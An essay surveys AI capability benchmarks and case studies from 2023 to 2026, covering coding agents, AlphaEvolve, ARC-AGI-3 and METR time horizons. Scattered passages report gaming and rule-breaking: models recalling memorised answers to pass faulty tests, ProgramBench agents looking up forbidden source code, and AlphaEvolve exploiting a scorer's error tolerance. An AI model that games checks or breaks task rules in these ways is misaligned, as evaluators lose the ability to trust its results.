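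The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported faults in the benchmark. Engineers had reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features nobody had asked for. Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%, however well it programmed.

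OpenAI also checked for contamination by using GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. A second model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce parts of the original material for some problems. Claude reproduced a comment from one project's code word for word, and Gemini reproduced a fix, including the line numbers, when given only the problem's identification number.

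Such memories helped models pass the faulty tests. The tests for one problem, taken from the website-building tool Django, required a new setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that this setting had appeared in about Django 4.1, and added it. A programmer who had never seen the later version would have had no reason to do so. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. They account for 6.2 percentage points of its score, about as much as the best score had risen in six months.

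OpenAI concluded that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and it stopped reporting them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also rates the benchmark's contamination risk as high. OpenAI showed that the models remembered some answers, but it didn't estimate what share of their successes depended on this. A small rise among the top scores could come from memory or from better programming. The results on whole projects suggest that memory isn't the main source of programming ability, at least for models like GPT-5.6 Sol.

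OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement after finding fewer and milder cases of contamination in it. Scores on its public problems have also climbed quickly, from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months, according to a later OpenAI post on coding evaluations. It also has faulty tests. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 789 attempts in which the hidden tests rejected reasonable solutions 24% of the time.

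### Languages with little to copy

Researchers can also test models in programming languages that offer little code to copy. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses five languages invented as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has only eight commands. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks mean anything, and a program in Shakespeare looks like the script of a play. When the researchers checked, GitHub had about 685,000 projects labelled Python, 2,028 labelled Brainfuck and 11 labelled Shakespeare. Companies also have no commercial reason to train models on these languages.

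The researchers gave five leading models the same 80 problems in each language, along with the language's documentation. The best models solved all 80 in Python or JavaScript. In the invented languages, the highest score was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, a language whose instructions lie on a two-dimensional grid. The model had up to five attempts and was told what had gone wrong after each. No model solved anything in Whitespace, and every problem solved in the invented languages was among the easiest 20. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points. In earlier work on Pyth, a language derived from Python, examples had raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%.

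The low scores reflect both the models' unfamiliarity with these languages and the languages' deliberate difficulty, and nobody can tell from the scores how much each contributed. A model with a general grasp of algorithms might have been expected to do better, since it was given the rules of each language. But the study had no human comparison, and few Python programmers could write a correct sorting program in Brainfuck without running and correcting it many times.

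Coding agents at first did only a little better. The benchmark's website, EsoLang-Bench, reported that OpenAI's agent Codex solved 13.8% of the Brainfuck problems when it could run its code. A follow-up in June 2026 had a very different result. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave six agents a permanent workspace in which they could edit files and run programs, and left out Unlambda, one of the original five languages. *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026), an article about the study, gives the average share of problems each agent solved:

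| Agent | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning setting) | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.3% |

The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing it directly. For example, a Brainfuck program can print a capital A by raising a cell to 65, the number that stands for that letter, and then printing it. Each plus sign raises the cell by one, and one line of Python can produce all 65 without miscounting. An agent can write similar Python functions for copying a cell or adding two cells, test each one, and combine them to solve a harder problem.

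In the earlier test, GPT-5.4 solved at most 11.2% of the problems in any of these languages, which was a poor guide to what it could do with better tools. Text memorised from Brainfuck projects can't plausibly explain a result of 99.7% in four rare languages. The agents relied heavily on their knowledge of Python, and translating one language into another is a standard technique that every compiler uses. They applied that technique where there was little finished code to copy, which is good evidence that they can build new programs from known designs. The weakest agent had the same kind of workspace but solved only about one problem in nine.

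## Code models from 2023 to 2026: new programs, designs and algorithms

The programs that agents wrote in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 were short. Writing a compiler is a far bigger job. A compiler translates human-readable code into instructions for a particular processor, and a single mistake in it can silently corrupt the programs it translates. In February 2026 Anthropic published a C compiler written by a team of its agents.

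### The Claude C Compiler

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how he ran 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel for two weeks without internet access. The agents wrote the compiler in about 100,000 lines of the language Rust, over nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000. It can build the database SQLite, the game Doom and a working copy of Linux for three families of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

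Each agent worked in a loop. It claimed a task by writing a small file that the others could see, did the work, merged its changes with everyone else's and started again in a fresh session with only the team's notes to go on. Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the software around the agents. For example, when the agents tried to compile Linux, all 16 kept hitting the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini solved this with a script that compiled most of Linux's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting system worked, the files that Claude's compiler got wrong were among those given to GCC. If it failed, the script could hand some of the suspect files back to GCC and try again. If only one file in 1,000 is bad, halving the suspects each time finds it in about ten tries. This let different agents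 work on different bugs.

The compiler still has serious limits. The code it produces runs more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. On ordinary PC processors, it relies on GCC for a small piece of start-up code, because its own version was over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. Towards the end, new features frequently broke old ones. Carlini tried hard to remove several of the limits, without much success.

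### What the reviewers found

Chris Lattner created LLVM, the compiler framework behind GCC's main rival. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) called the project a milestone because the agents had kept a whole system coherent, not just its individual functions. He compared it to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. He also wrote, "I see nothing novel in this implementation." The compiler has the structure that university courses teach, and some of its internal names, such as GetElementPtr and Mem2Reg, come from LLVM. Lattner thought Claude had in effect translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust. He didn't object, since he had learned from GCC himself.

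In Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, the compiler writer Derek Jones says he also suspected copying at first, because the code was so well organised. He searched for some of its comments and found no matches. Waldek Hebisch (2026) replied on the comp.compilers newsgroup that this proved little, because a program can rename variables and rearrange control structures, and fitting borrowed parts together changes them further. He thought the first version of the lexer, the part that splits text into words and symbols, could have come from a textbook.

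Measuring containment wouldn't settle the matter either, because even a faithful translation of LLVM's C++ into Rust would score close to zero. It therefore remains unclear how much the agents translated and how much they worked out themselves. The design is plainly an old one, but Carlini had asked for a compiler compatible with GCC and had specified a standard internal form in which each variable receives a value only once. A human team with those instructions would probably have built something conventional too. Lattner's review shows that the agents didn't invent a new design, but it doesn't show that they were unable to.

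In Jones's tests, the compiler handled rare features of C, including complex numbers and awkward rules about where a name is valid. But it accepted many incorrect programs that the C standard requires a compiler to reject. One such program does arithmetic on whole records, such as adding one customer's name and address to another's. Jones attributes this to the model having learned from published code, which compiles and so contains none of these errors.

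The agents' tests may be just as much to blame. Building Linux, SQLite and Doom shows that the compiler accepts correct programs, but doesn't test whether it rejects incorrect ones. Jones found a similar gap in the optimiser. The source includes code for calculating a repeated expression only once, yet in the few cases he tried, the compiler's output still calculated it every time. Ordinary programs run correctly either way. Lattner, too, thought several design choices were aimed at passing tests rather than at handling C in general. Adding tests would probably close the first gap, and Jones notes that a free collection already covers the standard's 80 relevant clauses, but a person had to notice the gap first.

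Testing also explains how the project could succeed. Jones calculates that a model with a 99% chance of getting each of the 351 source files right would have only a 2.9% chance of getting them all right in one pass. With tests, the agents could keep finding and repairing their mistakes.

### Translating Bun

Porting an existing program to another language takes less design than writing a new compiler. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a popular program for running and packaging JavaScript. He wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. Many of Bun's crashes and leaks came from releasing memory twice or forgetting to release it, and Rust's compiler catches many such errors.

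In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days, for about $165,000. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express each pattern in the Zig code in Rust, and had it write a guide. Then he tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. One agent translated each file, while two others saw only the resulting changes and were told to assume the changes were wrong. On the full set, agents soon began undoing one another's work by using the version-control system carelessly, so he banned the commands responsible. About 64 agents were running at the peak. The first complete draft didn't work at all,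 and further rounds of agents repaired it until it compiled, started and passed Bun's tests.

Bun already had an unusually good set of tests. They were written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged against either version, and a full run on one Linux system made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port only after every test had passed on six platforms, with none skipped or deleted.

Nineteen known faults still got through, all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but means different things. For example, Zig's `assert` always evaluates the expression inside it, while Rust leaves `debug_assert!` out of the released version of a program, so any necessary work in the expression no longer happens. The port is in wide use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Anthropic's coding tool,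 Claude Code, and takes this as confirmation that it runs the new Bun.

Few people before 2026 would have expected software to port half a million lines of code in under two weeks. The port doesn't show whether the software can design a program, because Sumner asked for one that kept the same architecture and looked as though a machine had converted it line by line.

### Rebuilding programs from their behaviour

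*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, gave agents a finished program that they could run but not read, along with its user documentation but no written specification. Agents had six hours, without internet access, to write a new program that behaved the same way, using any language and structure. The 200 tasks range from small utilities to the video software FFmpeg, and the original programs have a median length of 8,635 lines. Hidden tests, typically about 770 per task, compared the two programs' output.

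None of the nine models reproduced any program completely. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. These results date from early May 2026. Within a week, Lieret (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 had fully solved the first task at two different reasoning settings, once in C and once in Python. Meta's rebuilding tests, described earlier, gave agents a written specification, and the best models from later that year solved about two-thirds of the projects. Better models account for some of this difference, and presumably it also helped that the agents didn't have to discover what the program should do.

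Yang and colleagues also tested how much the agents relied on memory by forbidding them to use the original program's language. A model that mostly recalls source code should then do worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the rest hardly changed. This is weaker evidence against recall than it appears, because a model might translate code it remembers, and the Bun port shows how well a model can translate. On the other hand, Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, which introduces a revised set of 50 tasks, points out that a model may have read a project's source in training and still be unable to work back from the program's behaviour to the code.

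The agents tended to put each program into a single file with long functions, whereas the median human-written original has 50 files. The hidden tests checked only the programs' behaviour, so they didn't penalise this. When the researchers allowed internet access, a panel of LLM judges judged that the three stronger models tested broke the rules on 20 to 36% of tasks, mostly by looking up the original source code. The judges often disagreed, so those rates are rough.

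A newer test is closer to what customers ask for. Replit, a company whose users build software by describing it, had agents build 17 web products modelled on well-known ones, adding features over 241 successive requests. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) reports that the three strongest models passed up to 98% of the 544 test plans, but at most 65% of their builds passed every plan. Small faults add up here, as they did in the long Tower of Hanoi solutions. Each product has 32 plans on average, so if failures were independent, a model that passed 98% of plans would build a perfect product about 52% of the time. The gap is closing, as the success rate on the benchmark's public products rose from 3% to 53% over three releases of one model family.

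### Karpathy's complaint about unusual code

All these projects closely resemble programs in the models' training data. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, complained in October 2025 that agents had been no help with nanochat, his compact program for training a small chatbot. In an interview excerpted by Willison (2025), he said they were very good at "stuff that occurs very often on the Internet", but that nanochat was "a fairly unique repository". He added that models were poor at writing code nobody had written before. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, wondered about this, because the techniques in nanochat appear in published papers and perhaps in other people's code. If so, the agents struggled more with an uncommon combination of known ideas than with new ones.

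Karpathy soon changed his mind about agents in general. According to The Decoder, he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025 and left about 80% to agents in December. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the trend had continued. Willison quotes him as saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December", though he attached "a number of asterisks". Carlini noticed a jump at about the same time. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was the first model in its series to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, and Opus 4.6 was the first to produce one that could build large projects.

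Karpathy's later remarks are about his programming in general, so they don't contradict his complaint about unusual code. The agents' success in Brainfuck suggests that unfamiliar notation is no longer much of an obstacle when they can run their code, but the Brainfuck problems were short and had exact answers.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Some systems are designed to find methods that nobody has written down. DeepMind's FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues published in December 2023, found such methods for the cap set problem.

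The card game Set illustrates the problem. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, with three possible values each. Three cards form a "set" if, on every feature, they are all alike or all different. The largest collection of cards that contains no set has 20 of the 81 cards. Mathematicians ask how large such a collection can be with more features. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and the largest collection anyone had found contained 496.

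For FunSearch, the researchers wrote a fixed program that goes through the cards in some order and keeps each one unless it would complete a set. A short function determines the order by giving every card a priority, and the LLM wrote only this function. Each prompt contained earlier versions, arranged from worse to better, and the model wrote another. The system then ran the new function, discarded it if it crashed or took too long, and otherwise recorded the size of the collection it produced. High-scoring functions were more likely to appear in later prompts. To keep the search from settling on one idea, FunSearch kept several separate populations of functions and periodically restarted the weakest ones from copies of the best.

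After about a million attempts, it had a function that produced a collection of 512. Anyone can check by computer that the collection is valid, and it wasn't in the training data, because nobody had known of it. The result is a better construction, but it doesn't prove that 512 is the maximum.

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on the same principle with stronger models. It can alter whole files instead of one function, and needs thousands of attempts rather than millions. DeepMind tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers that the company says recovers 0.7% of its worldwide computing capacity.

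### The dispute over 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices, or tables of numbers, with 48 multiplications, which works even when the entries are complex numbers. The school method for two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4×4 matrix is also a 2×2 matrix whose entries are 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. DeepMind called AlphaEvolve's method the first improvement on Strassen's for 4×4 complex matrices in 56 years.

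Readers soon pointed out that Shmuel Winograd had published a method in 1968 that also takes 48. It rests on the identity

$$x_1y_1+x_2y_2=(x_1+y_2)(x_2+y_1)-x_1x_2-y_1y_2$$

Here the $x$ values come from a row of the first matrix and the $y$ values from a column of the second. The product $x_1x_2$ depends only on the row, so one can calculate it once and reuse it for every column, and likewise for $y_1y_2$. Each of the 16 entries of the answer then needs two new multiplications, for 32 in all. The four rows and four columns need two each, which adds 16 and brings the total to 48. In 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46.

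Both claims are correct, because the methods do different things. Multiplying out the right-hand side of Winograd's identity produces $y_2x_2$, which must equal $x_2y_2$. That is true of numbers but not of matrices in general, so his trick fails when the entries are themselves blocks. AlphaEvolve's scheme still works on blocks, so one can apply it repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. Matrices with 4,096 rows and columns take six levels and need $48^6$ multiplications instead of $49^6$, about 12% fewer, though the extra additions may cancel this saving in practice. In 2022 an earlier DeepMind system had found a repeatable scheme with 47 multiplications, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

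The scheme was therefore new in the sense that matters to specialists, although it was already known that 4×4 matrices could be multiplied with 48 multiplications. Within weeks, the mathematicians Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic built on the scheme by transforming it into a version that doesn't need complex numbers.

### The model, the search and the scorer

The LLM in AlphaEvolve repeatedly revised a program that looks for matrix multiplication schemes by numerical optimisation. A version of that program, rather than the LLM itself, found the scheme with 48 multiplications. People had chosen the problem, expressed it in a form that a computer could search, and written the code that scored each attempt. It would therefore be misleading to say that an LLM thought of methods like this one.

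DeepMind removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time to test how much each contributed. The system did worse when every attempt started from the original program instead of from earlier successes, when the prompt left out background on the problem, and when only a small model wrote the changes. So the model matters, and its contribution is fairly clear. Random edits to a program nearly always break it, while an LLM's edits usually run and sometimes contain a sensible idea. But the model behind FunSearch was weak even by the standards of 2023, and nearly all of its million attempts were useless, so nobody could have picked out the good one without the scorer.

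The scorer also has to be right. In late 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues reported on using AlphaEvolve for 67 problems. One problem was to arrange points so that certain distances were exactly equal. Their scoring code allowed a tiny error, and the system placed the points so close together that the differences between the distances fell within it. The answer passed the check but was worthless. The C compiler that accepts invalid programs has a similar flaw, but in that case the check was missing from the tests.

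### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to test for novelty because proofs can be checked and specialists know most of what others have proved, but it is still easy to mistake an old result for a new one. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding solutions that other people had already published. Weil deleted his post.

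A better example came in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved Erdős problem 728, which asks when one product of factorials divides another. The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Tao considered this a milestone because the AI tools had worked more or less autonomously and nobody could find the result in earlier papers. He also noted that people had found similar results with similar proofs.

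Lean removes nearly all doubt about whether such a proof is valid. It doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the question Erdős meant, which people on the website had to reconstruct from ambiguous wording, and it doesn't compare the proof with the literature. Problem 728 suggests that a model can prove something new by adapting known techniques. Most papers by human mathematicians do the same, so this is a real form of novelty, though considerably less novel than a new theory.

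### Work that no program can score

Lattner distinguishes implementing known abstractions from inventing new ones. He thinks compilers advanced through conceptual leaps, such as new ways of representing a program internally. Agents improve by trying things and measuring the result, but he argues that this doesn't help with invention because there is no test suite for an idea that doesn't exist.

That is slightly too strong. Nobody had the 512-card collection either, but candidate collections were easy to score by size. A new abstraction is harder to score because its value takes so long to appear. LLVM's value became clear over years, as other people built compilers for languages such as Swift and Rust on top of it. A search that needs thousands of scored attempts can't wait years for each score.

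A quicker substitute is to keep changing the requirements and see whether the code still works. The data company Snorkel AI publishes results from a benchmark of this kind, with 36 problems and 196 checkpoints. By the benchmark's strictest measure, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 14 to 16% of the checkpoints, but they scored 66 to 74% on core functions. These results fit Carlini's experience of new features breaking old ones. They don't show how well human programmers would do on the same checkpoints.

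Sometimes the available score doesn't measure whether a program is scientifically correct. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight scientific programs. In one case, agents rebuilt STAR, which matches fragments of genetic code to their place in a genome. The new program agreed with the old one on more than 99.8% of 10,000 short fragments from yeast. Across the eight projects, however, the agents could not reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct. Agreement with STAR can't reveal a scientific mistake in STAR, because a perfect copy would contain it too.

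There is little evidence either way on whether code models can create new abstractions. Carlini wanted compatibility with GCC, Sumner wanted the same Bun as before, and ProgramBench rewards identical behaviour, so none of the three rewarded a better design.

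## From 2024 to 2026: tests on unfamiliar games and long tasks

Models have trained on enormous amounts of code and mathematics, so success in those fields doesn't show how well they handle unfamiliar problems. The ARC-AGI tests use puzzles and games that should be new to anyone who takes them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task an agent can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need.

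### Grid puzzles

Chollet's 2019 ARC test is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, at most 30 cells by 30. The test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. In a made-up example, the first grids contain red outlines, and in the second grids all but one of the outlines are filled with yellow. The unfilled outline has a gap in it, so the rule must depend on whether an outline is closed. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

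Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering one answer doesn't help with the next, and the official test puzzles are private. These safeguards against memorisation worked well for five years. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations, and LLMs without reasoning training still did poorly in 2026. In December 2024, however, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained it on most of the public practice puzzles, but it hadn't seen the test puzzles.

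ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles in the same format that combine several rules or use symbols whose meaning the test-taker must work out. People spend about five minutes on each. The best LLM scores rose from about 3% to about 95% in 2026.

The foundation suspects that some of this rise came from practice. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The private puzzles would then be new examples of a familiar type. Google's Gemini 3 wrote in its reasoning that colour 3 was green and colour 6 magenta. Those are the colours ARC uses, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. This is strong evidence that Gemini 3 had trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show how much of its score depended on that training. Practice on invented puzzles can help. A team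 from NVIDIA used such puzzles to win the 2025 contest with 24%, with a model of only 4 billion parameters.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists exploration, planning, memory and finding a goal among the abilities the games were meant to require. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level is easy enough to teach the basic idea, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

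The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. There are 25 public games. The 110 private ones are harder and deliberately use different mechanics, so practising on the public games should help less than it did with the grid puzzles.

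The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of the ten completed every level. So the claim means that some people can solve each game, but a typical person might well score below 100%.

A player's score depends on the number of actions used. *ARC-AGI-3* and *VISTA* (2026), a paper about a harness for the games, describe the calculation. For each completed level,

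$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the agent took and $h$ is the median among the people who completed the level. (The foundation's paper prints the cap inside the square, but the official scorer applies it as shown.) An agent that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%, at which point the testers stop it. Later levels count for more. Here is a made-up game with five levels:

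| Level | Weight | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (1.56 before the cap) |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0 |

The score for the game is the weighted average:

$$\frac{1(1.15)+2(1.00)+3(0.25)+4(0.64)+5(0)}{15}=\frac{6.46}{15}\approx 43\%$$

An agent that completes only the first four levels can score at most 10/15, or 67%, however efficient it is. The overall score is the average over all the games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between them. The test measures how much experience of a game a model needs, not how much computing it uses.

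### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, at 0.50%, and GPT-5.4 got 0.20%. In July 2026 OpenAI objected that the official harness was lowering its models' scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed the conversation when it grew too long.

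When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the foundation tested it both ways. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the only thing a model carries from one move to the next is the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for managing context, so Astra's hidden reasoning also carried over. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on 55 private games:

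| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Many news reports, including one by TNW, compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's later article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. It also notes that Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort.

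The headline goes too far, though. Both harnesses ran the same model, and the adapter didn't contain any hints about the games. Astra must have been able to work out nearly all of them, and it lost many of those points when it had to rely on its own notes. This is very different from using a harness written for particular games. The foundation had hired researchers to build harnesses with three public games in mind, and then tried them on the rest. With one of these, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The strategy that people had supplied didn't generalise.

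The foundation prefers the Standard harness as a test for AGI because it thinks an AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. But people don't lose their train of thought after every move, so it isn't obvious that a model should have to. The Standard score is better for comparing companies, and the adapter score is a better estimate of what Astra can do in a game of this kind. Neither score measures how Astra would do where nobody has built a good way to keep its context.

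Astra was also efficient. In the adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could complete the games. But the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the human testers cost about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

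The human testers were members of the public seeing each game for the first time. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how many similar games Astra had practised on. If it had trained on thousands, its 96% would be partly a comparison between an experienced player and beginners. On Chollet's definition of intelligence, the extra experience would count against Astra. But Astra would still have worked out the rules of games it had never seen, whereas A3C could not adapt when researchers raised the paddle in *Breakout*. Such training would therefore weaken the evidence that Astra can learn any unfamiliar task, but most of the evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games of this sort would remain.

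ARC Prize says that Astra has made meaningful progress towards generalisation, but that it is not claiming Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no randomness, and most work has none of these features.

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled contractors first do most of the tasks themselves, and that METR averages their successful times to get each task's length. An agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

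$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person $t$ minutes, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length.

On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, which AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview, rounds to 4 hours 50. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes 3.42 doublings. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so $\beta = 1.386/3.42 = 0.405$. Eight hours is another 0.73 doublings beyond 289 minutes, which gives

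$$p(480)=\frac{1}{1+e^{0.405\times 0.73}}\approx 0.43$$

By this estimate, Opus 4.5 would complete about 43% of eight-hour tasks. The curve is so shallow that it also predicts a 20% success rate on tasks of about 52 hours, and a 99% success rate only on tasks of about seven seconds. These last two figures come from the fitted curve, not from measurements. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

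A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work on its own. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. A 50% success rate at a given task length also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on every task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The contractors also started with no knowledge of the project. METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer, and someone who already knows the code might do the same work much faster.

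### The trend and its ceiling

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold per year. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks. METR (2026) used these to estimate a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, or 17-fold growth per year, compared with 109 days on the old tasks. GPT-5's estimated horizon was 55% longer on the new tasks and Opus 4.5's was 11% longer, so the estimates depend considerably on the choice of tasks.

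By May 2026 this set, too, could no longer measure the best models well. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the set had too few tasks that long.

METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the earlier trend. Models did worse on some of METR's new tasks that call for judgement. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time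 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. Such an error shifts the trend line without changing its slope if it affects all tasks equally. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, but he couldn't test for one without more data.

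A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, and found that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes is near the top of this range, where a small change in its success rate could move the horizon a lot.

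Another criticism matters more for generalisation. *How to game the METR plot* observes that many of the longer tasks in the older set were cybersecurity exercises and machine-learning jobs, which companies deliberately train their models on. Even if the companies aren't trying to improve their METR results, the trend could reflect real progress only in the kinds of work they train for. The critique also counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most at the time, so solving one or two more could lengthen a model's horizon considerably.

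### From test scores to finished work

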